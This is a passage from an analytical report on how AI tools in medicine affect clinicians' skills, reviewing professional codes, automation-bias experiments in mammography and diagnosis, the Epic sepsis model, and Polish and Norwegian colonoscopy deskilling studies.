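In Ireland, the Medical Council's statement refers to continuous professional development, which Mondaq takes to include understanding AI's benefits and especially its risks. This is again AI literacy, and a doctor who knows that a sepsis model misses some patients may still fail to recognise one of them at the bedside. The Council's rule that final authority lies with the doctor's own reasoning assumes that the doctor can reason unaided, but an assumption gives hospitals no reason to schedule practice. For general practice training, the Irish College of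 GPs' *Medical Technology and Artificial Intelligence* explicitly includes maintaining independent clinical reasoning. A curriculum may be a good place for this duty because trainers assess trainees against it, but it does little for doctors who qualified years ago.

It is unclear whether Russia's codes impose a duty to preserve knowledge and skills. Doctors' skills are not among the principles that GxP News lists from the health ministry's 2024 code, nor do they appear in the AI Alliance's introduction to the newer joint code, but the codes themselves could still contain such a clause.

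### Four reasons to keep a skill

The codes mostly treat clinical skill as a single thing that doctors either keep or lose. But the duty to maintain clinical skills has at least four justifications, and each applies to different skills.

The most familiar reason for keeping clinical skills is to cover for the system when it fails. Hospitals lose software to cyberattacks, failed updates and power cuts, and somebody has to do the work in the meantime. This assumes that the work can't wait and that nobody else can take it over. A patient with suspected sepsis can't wait, but a screening programme can usually leave its mammograms unread for two days without much harm. A second product from another supplier could also cover some outages. Skill may not be enough by itself, either. If a hospital had used the software to halve its radiology staff, the remaining radiologists could finish only half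 the scans during an outage, however skilled they were.

Clinicians also need skill to judge the system's output, and the ACP ranks this reason highest. It assumes that people who can do a task well are better at noticing when software does it badly. This is plausible, but only experiments can establish how far it is true. Even skilled clinicians cannot check some outputs. Bennett and colleagues suggest that some models may uncover patterns in heart scans that are "beyond human perception". If software predicts heart failure from a scan that looks normal to every expert, a cardiologist has nothing to compare the prediction with. Only the later health of many such patients will show whether the software was right.

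Future doctors need cases to learn on and people to teach them, and both can disappear quickly. Laboratories in the United Kingdom used to examine cervical screening samples under a microscope as the first test. They now test for human papillomavirus first and examine only the positive samples. According to a scoping review reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), case volumes fell by 80% to 85% and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to eight, with major implications for training capacity. A change of test caused this decline, but AI could have the same effect elsewhere by taking over the routine cases on which trainees start. Still, the need to train future doctors only requires a skill to survive somewhere. Eight laboratories may be enough to preserve cervical cytology, and a family doctor does not need to learn it.

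The remaining reason to keep clinical skills is independence from vendors and employers. If doctors can't work without a product, they can't credibly refuse it when the supplier raises the price or when management buys a new version they distrust. The WMA insists on clinical independence and opposes making AI use a condition of licensure or payment. Both positions would mean less if doctors could no longer work without AI, though the WMA doesn't give this as a reason for its skills clause. However, doctors already depend on manufacturers for scanners and laboratory analysers, and few would say they have lost their independence as a result. A hospital can also protect itself with a contract that is easy to leave. Since independence strengthens doctors' own bargaining position too, it is a weak basis for any rule that makes care slower or worse.

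The skills differ widely even within a single department. Most up-to-date ultrasound machines can automatically measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

| Reason for the duty | Skill it protects | Who needs that skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cover when the software fails | Estimating quickly, by eye, how well the heart is pumping | Someone on every shift that scans emergency patients |
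| Judging the output | Recognising a poor image, or an outline of the chamber that the software drew wrongly | Everyone who signs a report |
| Training successors | Doing the full measurement by hand, and teaching it | Trainees and a smaller number of teachers |
| Independence from vendors and employers | Measuring a sample of scans by hand to compare rival products | Staff who choose and audit the software |

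A code that covered only outages would let the department give up every skill except the quick estimate. That estimate would be enough to start treating a patient who had collapsed, but too coarse for someone on chemotherapy that can damage the heart. Bennett and colleagues point out that misjudging such a patient's ejection fraction can needlessly delay treatment.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

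Deskilling affects clinicians who were once good at the task. Suppose an endoscopist found polyps reliably for ten years, then worked for several more with software that marks lesions. If, with the software off, she now misses polyps she would once have seen, she has lost skill.

Never-skilling means that a trainee never learns a skill because the system does the work. Software that guides the ultrasound probe can help people with little training get usable images of the heart. Bennett and colleagues welcome this for places with few specialists, but warn that these operators may lack the basic knowledge to recognise a poor view, an artefact or an important abnormality. Someone who trained only with the guidance on might scan competently for years before anyone discovered that they lacked this knowledge.

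Mis-skilling happens when a clinician learns an AI system's errors as sound practice. Daneshvar and colleagues cite studies in which some dermatology algorithms performed worse on darker skin. A trainee who trusted such a tool could learn to mistake early melanomas on dark skin for harmless moles, and keep making that mistake when working without the software.

These failures need different remedies. Practice may restore the endoscopist's lost skill. The ultrasound trainee never had the skill and needs to learn the basics before, or alongside, the guidance. More practice could make the dermatology trainee worse, since she would be rehearsing an error. She needs to compare her answers with biopsy results.

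These cases also differ in how easily a hospital could detect them. It can compare the endoscopist with her earlier record, but it has no such baseline for the ultrasound trainee. The dermatology trainee's case is the hardest to detect, because a hospital that tracked AI recommendations against her final decisions, as the WMA wants, would see almost perfect agreement.

The wording of the WMA's clause fits deskilling best, because doctors can "maintain" only skills they already have, and refreshers are for skills they once learned. The ACP's 2026 paper goes further by singling out trainees. The duty to appraise outputs critically helps somewhat with mis-skilling, but a trainee can't use it to catch an error that she has learned to regard as correct.

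### Which skills can lapse?

Medicine has always dropped skills. Doctors once tasted urine to detect diabetes, and no patient is worse off because medical schools stopped teaching this. A rule requiring doctors to keep every skill would take time from learning something more useful.

The American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that physicians' tasks will change. It has been adamant that AI cannot replace doctors, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). But the objective of *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Under the framework, physicians keep five responsibilities: maintaining trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and advancing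 the profession. They would help to decide which work stays with them and which can go to other staff, patients or technology.

The fifth responsibility limits how much can lapse. It requires physicians to prepare their successors while preserving "the independent clinical expertise required to exercise judgment", to provide oversight and to remain accountable. The AMA would therefore let doctors give up tasks, which works only if they can keep their expertise without doing those tasks. A cardiologist may have learned to recognise a badly drawn outline of the heart by drawing hundreds herself. If that is how the skill develops, a training programme that drops the drawing will eventually lose the recognition too. The framework contains no answer to this problem.

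It also contains no list of skills to keep. The accompanying plan, the American Medical Association's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, leaves clinical professionals to establish the necessary competencies together, and lists this as a short-term outcome without a date. In the long term, the plan calls for clinical expertise to be preserved but "focused where human interaction and judgment delivers the greatest value", which could justify keeping or dropping nearly any skill.

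Surgeons have already been through a change of this kind. Keyhole surgery has replaced open surgery for most gallbladder removals, and patients recover faster, but younger surgeons get much less practice at the open operation. When bleeding or scarring makes the keyhole approach unsafe, the surgeon still has to switch to an open operation partway through, so the few patients who need the old skill tend to be difficult cases. Something similar may be true of heart scans, since Bennett and colleagues report that AI tools need more corrections when the image quality is fair or poor.

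Keeping a skill through regular use can also disadvantage patients. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which human readers' estimates of the same heart's ejection fraction can vary by up to 14 percentage points in either direction, and software is increasingly able to reduce that variation. If a department measured every fifth patient by hand to keep its staff in practice, those patients might get a less consistent result for the benefit of others. To avoid this, staff could measure by hand and then run the software before anyone signs the report, but the department would lose some of the time the software saves.

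A more radical view is that deskilling is a reason to rely on doctors less. In a JAMA article quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and two businessmen with interests in health AI predict that the gap between AI and physicians will widen, partly because AI erodes physicians' skills. Even if they are right about the gap, that doesn't mean a hospital can do without those skills when its system fails.

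### A test for which skills to keep

A code would need criteria for deciding which skills clinicians must keep. If the system failed or gave a wrong answer, and a patient would suffer serious harm before another safeguard could act because nobody within reach had a particular skill, that skill has to be kept. The need to have someone within reach also indicates how many people need the skill and where. The criteria would also have to cover whether clinicians develop some other essential skill by practising this one. The code would then need to set a minimum standard of unassisted performance, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a clinician had kept the skill.

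Recognising sepsis at the bedside clearly passes the test. A patient can die within hours, so every ward needs someone on each shift who can do it. Examining cervical samples under a microscope also passes, but a few specialist centres can hold the skill because the samples can travel. Tasting urine fails, since a laboratory can repeat a doubtful glucose test by other means. Measuring the ejection fraction by hand is harder to classify. In most cases an outage would only delay the result, but a wrong answer could do harm if nobody noticed it. Researchers would have to find out whether staff need to keep measuring by hand to notice such errors.

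At least a few people must keep their skills even in tasks that AI performs alone, because the ACP wants a clinician available as a fallback, and that clinician has to know how to do the task.

As an international federation, the WMA can't apply this test to every specialty, and the answers will change as systems become more reliable. It could adopt the test and leave the lists of skills to specialty societies, which know the tasks and can revise their guidance more often. The British Society of Echocardiography already expects to review its AI position regularly, so it could add a list at the next revision.

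## Do clinicians catch the system's errors when they review its output?

Rules on human control protect patients only if the clinician who reviews an output is an independent check on the software. The American College of Physicians (ACP) assumes this independence when it argues that physicians need their skills to catch AI errors, and the WMA assumes it when it asks a physician to review every output. A radiologist, for example, is an independent check if her chance of finding a cancer that the software missed is the same whether or not she has seen the software's result. If the result changes where she looks or what she concludes, she will repeat some of the software's errors.

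In their 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies describe the hope that a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes, but note that recent studies cast doubt on it. Bennett and colleagues warn that automation bias may lead health professionals to overlook errors. To test whether clinicians catch AI errors, researchers have planted errors in AI advice or chosen cases that an AI system gets wrong, then measured how clinicians perform.

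### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and saw a suggested rating presented as coming from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

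| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would barely be able to tell beginners from experts. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the experts misrated more than half of the mammograms. Beginners followed suggestions that were too high significantly more often than either of the other groups.

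The experiment had no group that read without suggestions, so part of the gap between good and bad advice must come from good advice raising the scores. If beginners working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly (an invented figure), bad advice lowered their score by about 40 points, not 60. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of this research, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in a clinic.

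Doctors also follow bad advice from colleagues. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions each participant saw were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality but relied on it just as much, so doctors who say they distrust AI may be just as likely to follow its bad advice.

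Among the radiologists, 27.54% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28.26% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 41.73% were wrong both times and 17.32% were right both times. Two cases per person are too few to tell which doctors are gullible and which are critical, since some would have misread a difficult X-ray without any advice. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who would be misled, so a hospital could not use them to choose its reviewers. Bad advice caused many wrong diagnoses on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

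The experiment was conducted online with a small number of cases, so it provides limited evidence about hospital work. The sample also leaned towards less experienced doctors. Still, the results suggest that it matters whether doctors see advice before or after they assess a case themselves. Doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software often presents its answer first.

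### When the software misses something

A wrong suggestion at least gives the radiologist something to examine. When software misses a cancer, nothing appears on the screen to disagree with.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a commercial AI product and ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes, then read the same cases six weeks later with the software's prompts. The researchers had chosen 14 cancers that the software missed, 14 normal cases in which it raised a false alarm, and 32 cases in which it was right.

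On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. This is better evidence than the 2023 experiment because the software was real and the same people read the same images with and without it. All ten read the images without AI first, so the order may explain part of the drop, but any memory of the cases should have helped them in the second round.

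The 71% also matters because it means the readers could find most of the 14 cancers, so they would have been a useful check on the software if they had not seen its output first. Some cancers are so faint that software and radiologists both miss them. If most of the 14 had been like that, human review would have added little under any conditions.

False alarms had a different effect. On the 14 normal cases that the software had marked, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These images were confusing even without the software's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes a normal mammogram on which the software displayed three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area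 on it without AI, but only two did so with the prompts. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

The contrast may arise because some errors take more effort to catch than others. A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking closely at one spot, but to find a cancer that the software missed, she has to search the whole image. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis for why AI helps in some tasks and not in others, but no trial has tested it.

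The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the missed cancers, the readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. But over 25 seconds, the median reading time when no prompts appeared, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to explain four or five extra missed cancers by itself. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because no prompt appeared.

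Expertise seems to protect clinicians better against a system's false alarms than against its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the marks were false, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. The NHS readers also had long experience, yet they missed many more cancers when no prompt appeared. The groups were tiny and the tasks different, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the ACP's argument for keeping skills is sound for false alarms but weaker for omissions.

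The NHS readers had little experience with AI, and they used one company's product. They had not had time to learn its weaknesses or to become complacent about them. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser worries that people used to a system that performs well may become complacent and overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

Prompts can also improve reading. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and had a 4% higher area under the curve (AUC) with AI. The AUC measures how well a reader or model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity and specificity did not change. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious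 areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers considered more efficient. That is true when the software has marked the right place, but radiologists would have less time to find a tumour it had not marked.

### An example with 1,000 cancers

Suppose that 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer, and the software misses 100 of them. If readers find 71% of those 100 cancers without seeing the software's output but 39% when they see it, they miss 29 in the first case and 61 in the second. On these figures, seeing the output causes readers to miss cancer in 32 more women.

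But the reader also sees prompts on the other 900 cancers. If the prompts helped her find 32 of these she would otherwise have missed, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points, the two effects would cancel out. A larger gain would leave patients better off overall. Such a gain is plausible, since AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial.

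The example illustrates how the harm arises but is not an estimate of its size, because the two percentages are medians from ten people and the figure of 100 missed cancers is an assumption. The software also missed a cancer in almost one case in four in the test set. In routine screening, if six in every 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, a reader will see a missed cancer about once in 1,700 examinations. Nobody knows how rarer errors would change the result. Readers may become more careful when they see many errors and stop looking for them when they almost never see one.

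### Wrong advice in fluent prose

With a language model, doctors have to check a whole line of reasoning instead of a mark on an image. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

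Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If these physicians did as well on those cases as the first group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. On that estimate, they resisted bad advice more often than they followed it, but wrong diagnoses rose from roughly one in ten to nearly four in ten. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers may have come from people who never saw the bad advice.

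The trial has some of the same weaknesses as the mammography experiment. It had no group without AI, half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong, and the patients were fictitious. Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors might rely on AI less if they received its advice only on request, but in the Pakistan trial the advice was optional and errors in it still lowered the scores.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, hypothesize why fluent text might mislead. If a complete account of the case arrives before the doctor has thought about it, the doctor may judge that account instead of building one, and may consider fewer alternatives as a result. The paper proposes testing this by comparing doctors who see the AI's account first with doctors who work through the same case before seeing it, and counting how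 many diagnoses each group comes up with and how many planted errors it catches. The Pakistani trial did not test this hypothesis, because the physicians decided for themselves whether to consult the advice.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish a doctor's formal authority over the decision from the practical ability to intervene. A doctor whose thinking the software has already narrowed still has full authority to overrule it, but may see no reason to.

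### Do explanations or training help?

Sánchez explains that software's explanations of its conclusions often fail to help doctors spot bad reasoning, although many people expect them to. An explanation might be a coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the conclusion. Most such explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the software has produced its answer, so they do not reproduce how the software reached it. A small change in the image can alter the explanation, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A persuasive explanation may make doctors trust the software more without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

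An experiment can seem to support explanations without testing whether they help clinicians catch errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as AI came with a mark on the X-ray, and those who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably. But all of the advice was correct, so the result shows that marks help physicians use good advice. The same marks might make bad advice more convincing. A proper test would include wrong advice with and without explanations. Explanations would count as a safeguard only if doctors rejected more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

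Dratsch has suggested other safeguards, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. One is to show the probability of each output. Gaube and colleagues' findings offer some support for this. Their participants were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong, so a visible warning might prompt a doubtful doctor to look again. Dratsch also says that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Medical codes already make doctors accountable, and participants in these experiments risked nothing by being wrong, so doctors may be more careful with real patients, although they also have less time.

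*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, is the most direct test of a warning signal. The trial randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on ratings by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

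This is encouraging, but planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green even though the advice was wrong. The trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it cannot show how much of the errors' effect the signal removed. And because the signal comes from other software, doctors still depend on software to know when to doubt the advice.

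The evidence on whether training helps is limited. Every physician in Qazi's trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, made no difference or gave physicians too much confidence in the tool. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random. The trial does show that 20 hours of AI literacy training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, which is a problem for codes that offer literacy as their main remedy. Gaube and colleagues suggest more specific training, in which doctors work through selected cases that show where a particular system does well and where it fails. A radiologist who knew that a product often missed a certain kind of tumour could search for it whether or not a prompt appeared. How to design such training is still an open question.

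### Errors that no single case reveals

Some of the software's faults become visible only across many patients, so even a reviewer it never influenced would miss them. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

In 2021 researchers published an external validation of the model, testing it on 38,455 hospital stays by patients other than those used to develop it. According to Sánchez, the AUC was 0.63, not far above chance, the model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Later evaluations varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47,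 which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

The 2021 figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model would have alerted staff to 22 of these, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms. A nurse who responds to the alerts could learn over several months that most of them are false, but she has no similar way to learn about the missed cases. Staff see ordinary good care if a doctor recognises sepsis in one of those patients without an alert, and a difficult case if nobody recognises it in time. They would have to review all the sepsis cases to find that the model missed two-thirds of them.

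A single case can make a poor model look good. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the first version's poor performance. A patient's score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics. If an alert followed, that doctor would probably agree with it, even though it gave her no new information.

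In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and it did better than the first version in all four, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. These made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

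To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient who scored 20 would then trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Even a skilled doctor who moved from one to the other could not work this out from her own patients. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to validate the model locally. For mammography, Clauser similarly recommends regularly testing each hospital's AI system on a separate set of cases that represents the hospital's own population. Hospitals do not always change systems after bad results. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the critical validation.

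Unfairness can be just as hard for a clinician to see in a single patient's case. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. As Sánchez recounts, it used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation that replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, the proportion of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who checked one patient's score against the record would have found nothing wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately. The researchers found the fault by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using data on 49,618 people.

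## Do clinicians lose skills when they work with AI?

The experiments on error-catching tested clinicians who could see the software's output. To find out whether clinicians lose skills, researchers have to switch the software off after a period of regular use and compare clinicians' performance with their performance before they started using it. Colonoscopy suits this kind of study because endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates prevent more cancers, so a fall in the rate matters to patients. The two main studies, one from Poland and one from Norway, had different results.

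### Poland: a fall in detection

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using lesion-marking AI software in late 2021. The centres were part of a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction so that staff could get used to the software.

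All 19 endoscopists were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after AI was introduced, with an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

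The study found no similar fall for advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. The endoscopists found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The endoscopists may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the endoscopists had hurried because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. They also did not know why doctors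 had referred more than a third of the patients.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern, even after adjustment. Zhou also notes that the detection rate was low throughout. American endoscopists have a target of 35%, so the result may not apply to them.

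The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, one of them from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why detection fell further at these two centres. But it fell at all four, and regression to the mean would explain that only if the group as a whole had happened to do unusually well in the three months before they began using AI.

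On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than on days without it but no higher than before the software arrived. Deskilling could explain this if the software made up for only part of the lost skill. Rushed examinations or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. Polish centres that had no AI in those months would make a useful comparison, because the suspension of screening presumably affected them too.

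If the fall is real, the randomised trials in which AI raised detection may have exaggerated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some endoscopists in those trials may have done worse on their unassisted procedures because they were using AI on the others. Zhou replies that judging this requires checking, for each trial, whether the endoscopists in the comparison group had been exposed to AI.

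### Norway: no significant change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Before it began, six of the endoscopists had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the patients in whom an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

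The experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced group found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. Of the 13 endoscopists, six did worse after removal than before AI, five did better and two stayed the same.

The less experienced group appears to have kept over half of its gain mostly because three of its seven members, who had all started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after AI was removed. The other four barely changed, going from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it was removed. The three went from 24.7% to 17.9%, but their 56 late procedures are too few to tell a real loss from chance.

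A lack of change is also harder to interpret when the endoscopists are still learning. The less experienced endoscopists did their last-phase procedures an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. If they would normally have improved in that time, the lack of change could hide a loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after 300 colonoscopies, and some of this group may have passed that point before the trial began.

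### Why the results may differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted procedures | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| AI use around the later unassisted procedures | Yes, on other days | No |
| What endoscopists had to find | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Experienced endoscopists' rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
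| Odds ratio for experienced endoscopists | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for patients' characteristics |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing is the most important difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they did their unassisted procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians did their last-phase procedures, on average, about four months after those with AI, so averaging could have hidden a dip that lasted a few weeks.

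The outcomes also differ, because the Polish study counted small adenomas and the Norwegian study did not. If the Polish endoscopists mostly overlooked small adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones, the Norwegian measure would not have detected an identical loss. Such a loss would also matter less to patients, since very small polyps rarely become cancerous.

The amount of AI use doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegians averaged 181 colonoscopies each with AI, while the Polish endoscopists averaged about 39 in the months analysed, plus a share of the excluded ones. If skill declined in proportion to AI use, the Norwegians should have lost more.

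The Norwegian endoscopists may, however, have relied on the software less than the Polish ones, and doctors who pay little attention to a system are unlikely to become dependent on it. The Norwegians' detection did not improve while they were using the software, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors were averse to it. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegians also had to turn the software on themselves, whereas in Poland it started automatically.

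Changes in the mix of patients may have hidden or exaggerated a loss of skill in Norway. In the less experienced group, the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% before AI to 15.1% after its removal, and the median age rose from 56 to 61. Endoscopists find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with bowel inflammation, so both changes would have raised the detection rate. The experienced group saw fewer patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer. These patients often have new polyps, so this change would have lowered the rate. The Polish researchers excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

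Only the Polish result is statistically significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. Both studies are therefore consistent with a loss of about two to five percentage points for an endoscopist who starts at 28%. The Norwegian interval also includes no change and a small gain. Overlap is only a rough guide, but a direct comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

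### How AI might weaken performance

Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, reviews explanations of how doctors might lose skills. The most familiar is lack of practice. When software takes over a task, clinicians have fewer chances to repeat it, make mistakes and correct them. This may well happen over years, but it fits the Polish results poorly. The endoscopists did an average of 42 unassisted colonoscopies each in the three months before AI and 34 in the period analysed afterwards, not counting the excluded procedures. Such a small drop in practice is unlikely to explain why people with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate.

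Reduced vigilance is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a lesion marker was running. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Both results suggest that people search less when they believe software is searching too, but neither establishes that they still search less once they know it is off.

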